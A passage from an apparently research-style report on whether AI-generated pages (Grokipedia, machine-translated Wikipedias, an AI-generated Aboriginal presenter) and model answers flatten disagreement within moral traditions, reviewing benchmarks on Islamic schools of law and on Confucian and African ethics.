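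The two sites also differ in how a reader can fix an omission. An adherent whose school is missing from a Wikipedia article can add it with a source, and anyone who objects has to argue the point on a public discussion page. On Grokipedia, the same person can only submit a suggestion. Yasseri and Mohammadi argue that Wikipedia's open disputes make its biases visible and correctable, while Grokipedia's biases stay hidden in the model and its instructions. Wikipedia's openness helps a tradition only if people who know it take part in editing.

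Grokipedia may have led people to improve Wikipedia. Mehdizadeh and colleagues describe a study in which Leung and Strumpf treated Grokipedia's launch as a natural experiment, using 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies. After the launch, biographies with a Grokipedia counterpart received more views and more human edits, and editing increased more where the two versions differed more. More editing does not always improve an article, but the study offers some evidence that machine-written text can prompt new human writing.

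### Chatbots that cite machine-written pages

A chatbot can also use a page without being trained on it, by searching the web while it answers a question. Searching doesn't change the model, so it is not evidence that AI-generated text returns to training data. But it lets one model's text reach another model's answers more directly. If a Grokipedia article omits an interpretation, a chatbot that relies on the article can omit it the same day.

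The Guardian tested this with GPT-5.2, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT cites Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source multiple times*, the model cited Grokipedia nine times in its answers to more than a dozen questions. It did so on more obscure subjects, such as the Iranian government's alleged links to the telecoms company MTN-Irancell, but not when testers prompted it to repeat false claims about the heavily covered January 6 insurrection. Anthropic's Claude also cited Grokipedia, in answers about petroleum production and Scottish ales. The test was too small to show how often this happens, but minority readings of a tradition are also obscure, with few competing pages for a search to find.

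Estimates of how often ChatGPT cites Grokipedia vary widely. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations, raising accuracy concerns* cites Ahrefs data showing that Grokipedia appeared in more than 263,000 ChatGPT answers to 13.6 million prompts, or about 1.9%. English Wikipedia appeared about 2.9 million times. Another firm, Profound, estimated that Grokipedia made up 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's citations. One answer can contain many citations, so the second figure should be lower, but that probably doesn't explain a roughly hundredfold gap. The firms may have used very different prompts. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT draws on a broad range of sources and shows readers which ones it used.

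Chatbots seem to use Grokipedia more than its small human readership would suggest. Law estimated that Wikipedia received 1,615 times as much traffic from search engines as Grokipedia, but only 70 times as many citations from AI systems. These numbers may be out of date. Stan Ventures, a marketing firm, reported in a blog post that Grokipedia's estimated search traffic fell by more than 80% between February and April 2026, and that ChatGPT was also citing it less.

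Chatbots cite other machine-written sites besides Grokipedia. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 English questions about politics, health and the environment. They ran the text of the pages each system cited through the detector Pangram, which classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. Somewhere between a tenth and a third of English web pages contain machine-written text, so these systems don't appear to screen it out very strictly.

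None of the questions was about religion or ethics. For politics and health, the researchers also dropped questions not relevant to the United States, because they lacked the expertise to judge sources on other regions. They mention experts' concern that chatbots use machine-written pages to fill "data voids", subjects with few authoritative pages. Many questions about Yoruba or Inuit ethics could fall into such a void, at least in English, but nobody seems to have tested this.

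### Machine translation in small-language Wikipedias

Wikipedia's problem with machine-written text is worst in languages with few speakers. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) begins with Kenneth Wehr, a German who took over the Greenlandic edition around 2021. He started by deleting almost all of it, because he thought the edition could not survive otherwise. Nearly all of its articles had come from people who did not speak Greenlandic. This was before the release of ChatGPT, and better tools have since made it easier to publish such pages in bulk.

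Volunteers on four African-language Wikipedias told MIT Technology Review that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the Wikipedia in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that over two-thirds of pages with more than several sentences contained some machine-translated text.

The African figures are estimates by volunteers, who may remember bad articles better than good ones. The Inuktitut figure counts every page with any machine-translated text, so the share of all text that is machine-translated could be much lower. Still, people who can read a language are probably a better guide than AI detectors, which perform badly outside the major languages.

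These estimates cover articles on all subjects, not just ethics. But a translation keeps the choices made in the original. Suppose an English article on a community's marriage customs relies on missionary accounts and describes one clan's practice as everyone's. A machine translation would give members of that community the same outsider's account in their own language. Anyone who then sorted web pages by language would group it with text by native speakers and might mistake it for an insider's view.

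Machine translation could also distort moral vocabulary. If English writers have loosely translated a local term as "respect", a translation program may turn "respect" into a local word other than the one the community uses. A fluent speaker would notice the error and could fix it quickly, but the volunteers' estimates are for articles that nobody has corrected. A competent editor can use machine translation to produce quick first drafts for an edition that has very few articles.

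MIT Technology Review also describes how the errors could feed back into later systems. AI systems learn new languages from text scraped from the internet, and for some small languages Wikipedia is the largest source online. Mistakes on those pages can make later translations worse. If volunteers publish those translations without correcting them, the next system has even more bad text to learn from.

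This is the most complete example of the loop among the cases here, although it concerns language more than moral content. The publication link is well supported. The selection link is likely because a developer who wants any Inuktitut text has few other sources. The training link follows from how models learn, but its size is unknown. Wehr's solution is limited because deleting a page from Wikipedia does not remove it from older web crawls.

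### An invented Aboriginal presenter

AI-generated accounts of a culture can also come from an invented person. "Bush Legend" is a set of social media pages on which Jarren, an AI-generated man who appears to be Aboriginal, meets Australian animals and shares facts about them. Guenzler (2026), in *Social media accounts featuring AI-generated Indigenous host slammed as 'digital Blackface'*, identified the person behind the pages as Keagan Mason, a South African living in New Zealand, and found that many followers seemed to think Jarren was real.

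Mason did disclose that the pages were artificial. Te Ao Māori News' *No mob no country* (2026) quotes him describing them as "digitally created for education & awareness". He also asked viewers to pay for subscriptions so he could work on the videos full time. The pages had about 200,000 followers across Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

Tamika Worrell, a Kamilaroi woman and senior lecturer in critical Indigenous studies, criticised the pages in an article for The Conversation, *Indigenous TikTok star 'Bush Legend' is actually AI-generated*. She mainly objects that outsiders are using AI to represent Indigenous peoples and knowledge without any relationship with those peoples or accountability to them. She calls the practice "AI Blakface" and writes that such personas often rely on stereotypes that "amalgamate and appropriate cultures". She also argues that any income should go to the communities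 whose culture the creator has used, and recommends several real Indigenous creators to follow instead.

Koori Curriculum, an education company, argues that an Aboriginal person belongs to a particular community and Country, the land to which that community has ties and duties, and answers to Elders and relatives. Jarren has no nation, and no community claims him. The videos instead surround him with generic signs of Aboriginality, including didgeridoo music and, in early versions, white body paint that imitated ochre. The company calls this "cultural flattening".

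Here the flattening merges many traditions into one. Aboriginal Australians belong to hundreds of groups with their own languages and laws. A viewer who hears a story from a Kamilaroi Elder can ask whose story it is and whether other Kamilaroi people tell it differently, but Jarren has no community where a viewer could look for disagreement.

The accountability objection would apply even if the videos were accurate and left out nothing important. It is about who has the standing to teach, and comparing a text with reference books can't settle that. Indigenous organisations raise similar issues about control over data. Reconciliation SA's *Beyond appropriation* adds the practical concern that such accounts take up space that could support Aboriginal people telling their own stories.

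However, Bush Legend is weak evidence about training. The videos are mainly about wildlife and contain little explicit moral teaching. Their words enter a text corpus only if someone puts them in writing, for example in a transcript, a caption or a web page. The articles criticising Jarren are ordinary web pages and may be easier for a crawler to collect than anything he says. A model trained on them might learn more about why people objected to the persona than about the stories in the videos. An invented teacher who also had a blog and ebooks would be a greater concern.

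### Tracing a page into a later model

Journalists and researchers chose these cases because something about them stood out, so they can't show how common such text is. There is also no direct evidence that any model has learned about a moral tradition from one of these sources. Grokipedia is large enough to matter if developers include it in training data. Its 737,930 pages, at Law's average of 3,942 words a page, came to about 2.9 billion words. Mehdizadeh and colleagues note that Wikipedia supplied about 3 billion tokens, or 3% of the weighted training mix, for OpenAI's GPT-3. They add that xAI has not disclosed what it trains Grok on.

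A distinctive error could help show whether a later model had learned from Grokipedia. The Indian Express reports that in the Guardian's tests, ChatGPT cited Grokipedia while repeating debunked claims about the historian Richard Evans and his work as an expert witness in David Irving's trial. If a false detail originated in a Grokipedia article and a later model repeated it with web search turned off, the model probably picked it up in training, either from the article or from a page that copied it.

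Flattening is much harder to trace this way, because a model that never mentions Xunzi could have learned that omission from human-written introductions.

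## Tests of what models write about Islamic law and ethics

Islamic law is well suited to testing whether models present a tradition as more uniform than it is, because its scholars have recorded their disagreements in unusual detail. Sunni Islam, the larger of the religion's two main branches, has four major schools of law (*madhhabs*): Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali. Each has its own method of deriving rulings from the Qur'an, hadith (reports of what Muhammad said and did) and other sources. Reference works list the schools' answers to the same question side by side, so researchers can check a model's answer against them.

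Muslim jurists call this kind of disagreement *ikhtilaf*. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as an expected and often productive result of principled interpretation, as long as it stays within reasonable bounds. A Maliki scholar can think the Hanafi school is wrong about a ruling and still consider the school legitimate.

### Rival rulings on congregational prayer

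The schools of Islamic law agree that Muslims must pray five times a day, but they disagree about whether they must pray together. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) uses this disagreement in a sample question and lists the rulings of three schools. The Shafi'is consider congregational prayer a communal obligation, which a community meets if enough of its members take part. The Hanbalis consider it an obligation on each individual, and the Malikis only recommend it.

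A model may lack information about the Maliki ruling on congregational prayer, which is a gap in knowledge. It may be able to give each school's ruling but mention only one when someone asks whether Muslims have to pray together. Or it may write "Islam requires Muslims to pray in congregation", which presents the Hanbali ruling as the ruling of Islam. Only the last two errors are flattening, though a model that lacks information about a ruling will leave it out as well. Researchers can test knowledge by naming a school and asking for its ruling. To test for flattening, they have to ask an open question and check which rulings the model includes.

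On many questions, there is little disagreement for a model to leave out. *SAHM* (2026), a benchmark of Arabic questions on Islamic finance, found a significant dispute between schools in 14.4% of its questions. The rate was 22% for *zakat*, the obligatory giving of alms, and 8% for interest on loans. In disputed cases, the grading accepts any legitimate ruling. This is fair to a model that answers from one school, but leaving out the others does not lower the model's score.

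### What models know about each school

Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025), in *Sacred or Synthetic?*, tested whether six models could state the ruling of a named school. They drew 120 questions, most of them about worship, from the Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia. Each question had an answer for each of the four schools in both Arabic and English, which made 960 question-answer pairs. One question is whether Muslims should hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. Abu Hanifa and Malik, the founders of the Hanafi and Maliki schools, held that they should not, because Muhammad's prayer for an absent king was a privilege only he had. Al-Shafi'i and Ahmad ibn Hanbal, who founded the other two schools, disagreed.

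In English, GPT-4o gave fully correct answers to 56% of the Hanafi questions, 49% of the Hanbali, 41% of the Shafi'i and 37% of the Maliki. Atif and colleagues suspect this is because more Hanafi material is available online. They write that Gemini 2.0 Flash did not show the same disparity, but in their results it scored 50% on Hanafi questions and 34% on Maliki ones. Fanar, an Arabic and English model developed in Qatar, scored more evenly, between 35% and 42%.

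Some of the Hanafi advantage could come from errors in the reference answers for the other schools, since the researchers knew the Hanafi school best and corrected several Hanafi entries in their dataset. But such errors can't explain much of GPT-4o's gap, because it almost disappeared in Arabic, where the model's scores ranged from 26% to 30%. In Abdelaal and colleagues' multiple-choice test, also in Arabic, GPT-4o correctly answered 75.9% of questions about Hanafi rulings and 76.9% of those about Maliki ones. GPT-4o therefore seems about equally accurate across the schools in Arabic, and any Hanafi advantage may be specific to English.

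All six models did worse in Arabic than in English, although the questions came from an Arabic source. GPT-4o's overall rate of fully correct answers fell from 46% to 28%. Its rate of completely wrong answers rose only from 17% to 19%, and partly correct answers made up most of the difference. Human graders agreed with each other less often on the Arabic answers, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

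Atif and colleagues also told the models to say "I don't know" if they had any doubt, and warned them that they would go to jail for a wrong answer. With the milder version of this prompt, Gemini declined about 90% of the Arabic questions but only 20% of the English ones. GPT-4o declined none of the English questions and got about 45% of them wrong. Declining protects readers from false rulings, but it doesn't help preserve variation, since a refusal leaves out every school's position.

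This test can't detect flattening, because the prompts named the school. The grading could even penalise a model for avoiding flattening. An answer that added relevant information beyond the question might be marked only partly correct, and a summary of the other schools' views could count as such an addition. Atif and colleagues acknowledge that answers with relevant additions arguably deserve full marks.

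*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) contains harder questions about 38 legal texts written between the eighth century and the present. The texts come from the four main Sunni schools, the small, literalist Zahiri school, and two schools of Shi'i Islam, the religion's other main branch. Nine models answered 718 questions. When the prompts included worked examples, the share of fully correct answers ranged from 30.96% for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than GPT-5, to 67.65% for GPT-5.

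Many of these questions are about the contents of particular books. In 83 of them, the model had to say whether an author mentions another jurist's opinion on a point and, if so, whose. The best score was 47%. Islamic legal literature preserves disagreement partly by recording rival opinions in this way, so the failure is relevant to flattening. But the questions are also very hard, since the answer can depend on a single page of an old manual. Elmahjub and colleagues favoured texts that are harder to find online, to make it less likely that the models had memorised them.

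The test also included 51 questions with a false assumption, such as one that attributes a well-known Hanafi treatise to the Maliki school. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B accepted the false assumption in 86% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 8%. Someone who names the wrong school when asking a weaker model for an article could easily publish the mistake, which would be a factual error rather than flattening.

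Only five questions asked for a comparison between jurists or schools, which is too few to rank the models. The printed example contrasts Abu Hanifa with his student Abu Yusuf. Both belong to the Hanafi school, so jurists disagree within schools as well as between them. A table with one ruling for each school can leave out this internal disagreement, and most of these tests use something close to such a table as their answer key. Abdelaal and colleagues note that their single source, a twentieth-century encyclopedia of the four schools, limits their coverage of minority opinions within each school.

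### Measuring a model's default school

Abdelaal and colleagues came closer to measuring flattening with 800 questions that have four correct answers, one from each Sunni school. The question names no school, and the model has to reply with a single letter. A model with no preference would choose each school's ruling about 200 times. If $n_k$ is the number of times it chooses school $k$, the size of its preference is

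$$\chi^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \frac{(n_k - 200)^2}{200},$$

which is zero if the choices are perfectly even and grows as they become more lopsided.

The researchers ran the test on 26 models in early 2026 and found no school of law that the models favoured in common. Gemini 3 Flash chose almost perfectly evenly among the schools, with a score of 0.32. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6% of the time, and models built mainly for Arabic chose the Hanafi ruling 32% to 33% of the time. Across all the models, those with greater knowledge of Islam tended to choose more evenly, though the correlation was moderate (−0.38).

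Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that the Arabic models learned their preference from texts from the Gulf, where they say Hanafi law predominates. This is doubtful because teams in Saudi Arabia and Qatar, both traditionally Hanbali countries, built four of the five models in this group.

The reported statistics also don't match the percentages. If GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling in 35.6% of 800 answers (about 285), its score must be at least 48, whatever its other answers were. A score above about 15 would be statistically significant even after the researchers' correction for testing 26 models. Yet they report that only Claude Opus 4.5, with a score of 16.06, passed this threshold. They may have calculated the scores from percentages instead of counts, which would make them eight times too small. In that case, more models have a real preference than the researchers report.

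Such a preference is harder to interpret. One sample question asks whether a previously married woman can marry without a guardian. The Hanafi answer is that the marriage is valid, and the other three answers are that it is invalid, in slightly different words. A model that rejects the Hanafi answer has to choose among three versions of the same verdict, so its choice may depend on the wording. If many questions are like this, the score partly measures something other than preference for a school.

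Abdelaal and colleagues chose equal shares for the schools because Sunnis regard them as equally valid. This is a reasonable standard for fairness, but it does not measure how much support each reading has. The Hanafi school is usually considered the largest, so a model that reproduced each school's share of followers would look biased on this test.

The biggest limitation is that the score combines hundreds of topics. A model could choose each school 200 times overall and still give the same ruling on congregational prayer every time someone asks. Every article based on those answers could then omit the other three schools. To detect this, researchers would have to ask the same open question many times and count the schools in the answers. The format also doesn't let a model say that the schools disagree. It shows which ruling a model picks when it can pick only one, but not whether the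 model would present that ruling as the Islamic position.

With those reservations, the preferences look fairly mild. Even GPT-5.1 chose another school's ruling in almost two-thirds of its answers. This skew is much weaker than the one towards Paris in the travel recommendations that Qadri and colleagues studied.

### How chatbots report disagreement

Akbar, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research*, studied chatbot answers from ordinary use. Participants in Australia and the United Kingdom asked questions about Islam using chatbots of their choice, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and DeepSeek. The researchers wrote 50 questions but based their conclusions on the 25 with complete responses.

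One question was "Is music allowed in Islam? Explain different opinions." The chatbots most often answered that music is permissible under certain conditions. DeepSeek leaned towards prohibition, and Claude sometimes added the Sufi (Islamic mystical) view that music can have a spiritual use. These answers show only that chatbots can describe a disagreement when asked to.

Even then, the descriptions were often vague. In one answer the researchers reproduce, the chatbot calls music a well-known area of disagreement and attributes the prohibition to "some scholars", without naming any. Akbar and colleagues found that unnamed opinions were common, as were answers that merged several opinions into one. Such an answer shows that readings of Islam differ, but the reader can't tell whether "some scholars" means most jurists in several schools or a handful of writers.

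A question about *wudu*, the ritual washing before prayer, gives better evidence of what chatbots mention without being asked. Participants asked only "What breaks wudu?", but the schools disagree about several possible answers, including eating camel meat, touching a woman, and bleeding or vomiting. The answers collected in Australia discussed these differences in detail, while those from the United Kingdom mostly kept to general principles. Answers from Claude and Gemini tended to take more account of the schools than those from ChatGPT and DeepSeek. This suggests that some chatbots mention disagreements unprompted, although the researchers can't rule out that the Australian participants asked for more detail.

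The participants also asked what to do after accidentally eating during a fast. Chatbots commonly repeated a hadith according to which God has fed the person, but mentioned exceptions in particular schools much less often. The Maliki school, for example, generally requires someone who forgets and eats during Ramadan to make up the day later. If a chatbot tells a reader in Morocco, where most people follow Maliki law, only that the fast still counts, it presents other schools' ruling as if all schools shared it.

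Akbar and colleagues rated the chatbots' legal reasoning at about 2.1 out of 5 and their sensitivity to differences between schools at 2.3, but their interpretation of the Qur'an at 4.4. The low scores agree with the examples, but they are judgments of a small set of answers from uncontrolled conversations. Different participants used different chatbots, so the comparison between products is especially weak.

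The researchers also noticed that many answers resembled material from a few websites, including IslamQA, SeekersGuidance and the Yaqeen Institute. They inferred this partly from shared wording, which can't show whether a chatbot learned from a site, searched it, or drew on another page that used the same phrases. If they are right, the narrowing begins with which human-written sites are prominent online, before any machine-written text is involved. Elmahjub and colleagues similarly warn that datasets that take all their fatwas (legal opinions) from one source could produce a "legal monoculture".

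### Shi'i law, theology and Sufi ethics

Most of this research covers only Sunni law. Abdelaal and colleagues excluded the Shi'i schools, whose followers they put at about 15% of the world's Muslims, but hope to add them later. The four Sunni schools all prohibit temporary marriage, a contract for a fixed period, but the Twelver school, the largest in Shi'i Islam, permits it. A test based only on Sunni law would therefore treat "Islam forbids temporary marriage" as a consensus, even though a major school disagrees.

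*IslamicLegalBench* includes Shi'i law, with four Twelver texts and three from the smaller Zaydi school. Elmahjub and colleagues say they would have had more to choose from if more Shi'i works were machine-readable. The same shortage probably affects the models, since developers can't train on undigitised books. But the main results are grouped by type of task instead of by school, so they don't show whether the models know Shi'i law less well.

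There is less evidence about ethical questions outside Islamic law. When Akbar and colleagues' participants asked about honesty and intentions, the chatbots gave very similar answers, often citing the same Qur'anic verse and the same hadith that actions are judged by intentions. This is weak evidence of flattening, because Muslims of all schools share these teachings. Abdelaal and colleagues mention another benchmark, IslamTrust, which measures agreement with consensus Islamic ethical teachings. GPT-4 scored 66.5%. Because the benchmark covers only matters of consensus, it can't show whether a model leaves out a disputed view.

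Muslim theologians have also disagreed about the more basic question of what makes an act good or bad. The Mu'tazilis, an early theological school, held that human reason can recognise some acts as good or bad in themselves. The Ash'aris, whose theology later became far more widespread, held that acts are good or bad because God commands or forbids them. If a model writes that "in Islam, right and wrong depend on God's command", its answer presents the Ash'ari view as the view of Islam as a whole. Abdelaal and colleagues list creed as a subject they could add to their benchmark, but their existing questions don't cover it. These studies cover Sufi ethics even less, and it appears mainly in some of Claude's answers about music.

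*IslamicTurathBench* (2026) goes beyond rulings to several disciplines of classical Islamic scholarship. One advanced question is about the authority of statements by Muhammad's companions. Al-Shafi'i's later doctrine was that such a statement is not binding proof. The model has to say how Shafi'i scholars applied this doctrine to a matter of worship that analogy can't settle, and the answer options include making an exception and applying the doctrine without exception. Questions at this level could show whether models know the debates within a school, which a list of the four schools' rulings can't show.

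When asked how to wake up for the dawn prayer, chatbots combined religious guidance with advice on sleep, alarms and building habits. Akbar and colleagues attribute this to the influence of self-help and productivity websites. The advice was reasonable because the person had a practical problem. Explaining the prayer itself as a productivity routine would be dominant-culture framing, but the study does not report any answer that did this.

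### Muftis, short answers and web explainers

One defence of giving a single ruling is that muftis, the scholars who issue fatwas, usually do the same. Atif and colleagues note that jurists train within a school and answer accordingly. Someone who wants to know whether to wash again before prayer needs an instruction, and four rulings with their proofs may not help. A list can also tempt people to pick the easiest ruling. When participants in Akbar and colleagues' study said that conflicting scholars confused them, the chatbots consistently told them to follow a qualified one and avoid "fatwa shopping".

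This is a good defence of some short answers. But people who consult a mufti often know which school he belongs to, and he can ask about their circumstances before he replies. He is also supposed to know what he is leaving out. Elmahjub and colleagues cite the medieval jurist al-Nawawi, who held that a qualified jurist must know the legitimate differences of opinion. They also report that Malaysian scholars recommend that an AI system either name the school it follows or draw on several sources. Naming the school takes only a few words, so brevity is a much better reason for omitting other rulings than for omitting the school's name.

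Some developers present the disagreement. *Ansari* (2026) describes an Islamic assistant that has had about 140,000 conversations so far. It is meant to report consensus where it exists and otherwise to present the different positions without choosing between schools. Its developers also require it to cite its sources, and they accept that its answers are longer, slower and more expensive as a result. These design goals do not show how often the assistant meets them.

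The comparison with a mufti is weakest for a web explainer. A chatbot user can say "I follow the Hanafi school" and get a different answer, but a Hanafi in Turkey, a Maliki in Morocco and a schoolteacher who knows nothing about either school all read the same text on a published page. If the schools disagree, the page should at least say so or name the school whose ruling it gives. "The schools differ on whether Muslims must pray in congregation" is no longer than a sentence that gives one school's answer. The page needs only one answer where the schools agree, as they seem to on most of the finance questions in *SAHM*.

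All of these tests measure models' answers to questions from researchers or volunteers. None covered published pages or the recent books on Islam that Originality.ai flagged as probably machine-written, and none involved training a later model on the answers. Editing before publication could reduce the flattening or make it worse. An editor who knows the subject might add the missing schools, while one trying to shorten an article might cut "according to the Hanafi school" and leave the ruling.

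## Tests of what models write about Confucian, African and Indigenous ethics

Fewer reference works list rival positions in Confucian, African and Indigenous ethics than in Islamic law, partly because many disagreements in these traditions concern what a person is or where goodness comes from. Anyone testing a model therefore has to work out the rival readings first. The tests below measured related things, such as knowledge of customs, agreement with national surveys, and the variety of answers a model gives when it speaks as a member of a group, but none worked out the rival readings and then counted them in a model's answers.

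### What Confucians disagree about

Mencius, who lived in the fourth century BC, based his view of human nature on the claim that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion before thinking of reward or reputation. He called this reaction the "sprout" of benevolence and named three other sprouts, which can grow into righteousness, propriety and wisdom. He thought that sprouts need tending and that bad surroundings can destroy them, so he was not claiming that everyone is already good.

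Xunzi, writing in the third century BC, argued that people are born with envy and a desire for gain, and that acting on these leads to conflict. He thought people become good through deliberate effort, with the help of teachers and of rituals that the ancient sages devised. He compared this to steaming and bending crooked wood. He and Mencius both thought that anyone could become a sage, but they disagreed about whether moral education develops inclinations people already have or gives them new ones. The statement "Confucians believe in self-cultivation" is true of both but leaves out this disagreement.

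Later Confucians disagreed about moral knowledge. In the *Great Learning*, a short Confucian classic, extending one's knowledge depends on "investigating things". Zhu Xi (1130–1200) took this to mean studying the principles in books, events and the natural world until one understands them. Wang Yangming (1472–1529) tried this by contemplating bamboo for seven days, and fell ill. He came to believe that people find moral principles in their own minds, and that knowing and acting are one. On his view, a son who can explain why he should care for his parents but neglects them does not yet know that he should.

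China's imperial examinations used Zhu Xi's commentaries as their standard from the early fourteenth century until 1905, so the number of surviving texts that follow him reflects official backing as well as how persuasive readers found him. A model that reproduced the proportions in those texts would represent the examination system fairly but might not represent what Confucians thought.

Modern scholars also disagree about how to classify Confucian ethics. Bryan Van Norden and others read the early Confucians as virtue ethicists who, somewhat like Aristotle, ask which traits make for a good life. Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont call Confucian ethics a "role ethics". They hold that a person has no self apart from relationships, and that living well means living well in roles such as daughter, friend or teacher. Critics reply that the classics also praise lasting traits of character, and that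 people sometimes need to step outside a role to see that it is corrupt.

Ames and Rosemont object that "virtue ethics" imposes a Greek idea of the self on Chinese texts. If they are right, a model that introduces Confucianism as "a form of virtue ethics" shows dominant-culture framing as well as flattening. Even if the label is a useful comparison, as Van Norden holds, a short introduction that uses it should mention that scholars dispute it.

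### Chinese texts and national averages

*Fùxì* (2025), a benchmark for understanding and generating classical Chinese, is the closest thing here to a test on Confucian texts. It tests American and Chinese models, including one named after Xunzi that its developers tuned for classical Chinese. Skill with the language helps a model read Mencius and Xunzi in the original, but a model could translate both perfectly and still mention only Mencius when asked what Confucians believe about human nature.

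In *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (2025), Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues tested whether models reflect the values of the culture that supplied their training text. They gave 200 prompts to GPT-4 and to ERNIE Bot, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Half were about individualism and half about "power distance", the extent to which people accept unequal power. On a scale from −2 to +2, GPT-4 scored 1.21 for individualism and −1.05 for power distance. ERNIE Bot scored −0.89 and 0.76.

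One prompt described Meiling, an engineer choosing between a personal project that could make her career and helping her team meet a deadline. GPT-4 advised her to protect most of her time for the project. ERNIE Bot advised her to help the team, on the grounds that the group's success matters more than anyone's ambition.

The study is weak evidence that training text caused this striking contrast. The researchers asked each question only once, at a setting that makes answers vary. In describing their method, they mention ERNIE Bot only as an example of the kind of Chinese model they chose. The two models also come from companies with different tuning methods and legal obligations, which could affect the advice.

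Fenech-Borg and colleagues used national scores from the psychologist Geert Hofstede to decide what counts as Chinese or American. They acknowledge that such averages miss the diversity within each country. The scores are an especially poor guide to Confucian ethics. In one of the paper's example scenarios, a junior employee openly challenges a manager in a meeting, and approving of the challenge counts as low power distance. Yet Confucians recognise a duty to remonstrate with superiors who are wrong, and a well-known passage in the *Xunzi* puts the Way above one's ruler and what is right above one's father. A Confucian could therefore approve of the employee, or object only to the manner of the challenge.

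Survey averages also provide some of the evidence that models can represent differences between cultures. Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, compared models with the World Values Survey, in which people in 55 countries rated how justifiable they found 19 things, such as divorce and cheating on taxes. For most models, the researchers took a sentence about a country and a topic, completed it with a favourable or an unfavourable moral term, and calculated

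$$\Delta = \log p(\text{favourable sentence}) - \log p(\text{unfavourable sentence}),$$

averaged over five pairs of terms. A positive value means that the model considers the favourable sentence more likely. They then measured how well these values, after rescaling, matched the survey's national averages.

Several older or smaller models had correlations near zero or below it. Gemma-9, a more recent model, reached 0.44 on this survey and 0.57 on a similar one by Pew. The researchers report that GPT-4o also did much better than the older models, but they had to ask it for a number directly, so its results are not comparable. The improvement is uneven, since Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters scored only 0.04 and −0.04. Mohammadi and colleagues also describe replacing missing survey answers with zero on a scale from 1 to 10, which would make a country look stricter if many of its people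 had declined to answer.

Even a perfect match between a model's average answers and a country's would reveal little about flattening. A country where half the people answer 1 and half answer 10 has the same average, 5.5, as a country where half answer 5 and half answer 6. A model could reproduce both averages without representing the deep moral division in the first country.

In *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, Mwesigwa (2025) objects to such tests more broadly, arguing that fixed definitions of culture risk stereotyping the people they describe. He proposes that testers ask when a cultural difference matters instead of starting with what a culture is. The paper contains no new data. It draws on the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, who held that people from different cultures could not communicate unless they shared some universals. He counted "sympathetic impartiality", a due concern for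 others, among them. Wiredu's view doesn't fit the common summary that Western ethics is about individuals and African ethics about the community.

### Person and community in African philosophy

African philosophers disagree about how far a community makes someone a person. In a 1984 essay, the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued that, in traditional African thought, people become full persons over time, not at birth, by taking part in the community and meeting its obligations, and that they can fail to do so. On his account, the community comes before the individual because it defines what a person is.

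The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye called this position radical and defended a moderate alternative, drawing on Akan thought. He agreed that people are social by nature, but argued that they also have reason, a moral sense and the capacity to choose, which the community does not give them. In his view, they can therefore judge the community's customs and have rights against it. Some critics, including Bernard Matolino, think Gyekye's position is closer to Menkiti's than he admits, because he still gives duties to the community priority over individual rights.

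*Ubuntu*, a word from the Nguni languages of southern Africa, means roughly humanity or humaneness. People often explain it with a proverb that translates as "a person is a person through other persons." In 2007, Thaddeus Metz, an American-born philosopher who works in South Africa, proposed a moral theory based on this idea, with the single principle that an act is right insofar as it promotes harmony. By harmony he means a relationship in which people think of themselves as part of a "we" and care about one another's good. In this theory, lying is wrong because someone who deceives others is not sharing a way of life with them.

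Metz presents this as a reconstruction, so it is a mistake to report it as what Africans have always believed. Jason van Niekerk objects that ubuntu is more fundamentally about realising one's own humanity, with harmony as the means. Others object that the theory leaves out ancestors and spiritual forces, or that the search for a single principle is a habit of Western moral philosophy. Someone who accepts the last objection may find even a complete summary of Metz's theory misleading as an introduction to ubuntu.

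Ubuntu is a southern African word, and it is a mistake to treat it as the ethics of all Africa. Related words exist in other Bantu languages, but Yoruba, Igbo and Akan are not Bantu languages and have their own moral vocabularies. Yoruba thinkers, for example, discuss *iwa*, or character, and the *omoluabi*, a person of good character. These ideas have similarities with ubuntu, but a reader who knows only ubuntu could not follow a Yoruba argument about when good character requires defying an elder.

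Writers on AI also make the mistake of equating ubuntu with African ethics. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024), which criticises the neglect of African languages and perspectives, describes ubuntu as moral beliefs that "define the African way of life". A model trained on such papers could learn the mistake from authors who want to correct Western bias. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) calls treatments of ubuntu and trust in the AI literature "somewhat superficial" and draws on African work outside that literature.

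### Tests of African norms

*AfriNORM* (Gali, Belay and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the norms and taboos that govern social interactions in African societies, using multiple-choice questions that each describe a scenario. The models were highly accurate in English but much less accurate in Yoruba. The researchers attribute the difference more to confusion about the norms than to a simple bias.

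*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tests models in more depth, with 296 questions about proverbs, kinship, burial, food, festivals and etiquette, based on Igbo sources. One asks what defines a good death in traditional Igbo cosmology. The wrong options include Western assumptions, customs of other ethnic groups and generalisations about Africa as a whole, so a model that treats Igbo ethics as a version of some common African ethics could choose a wrong answer.

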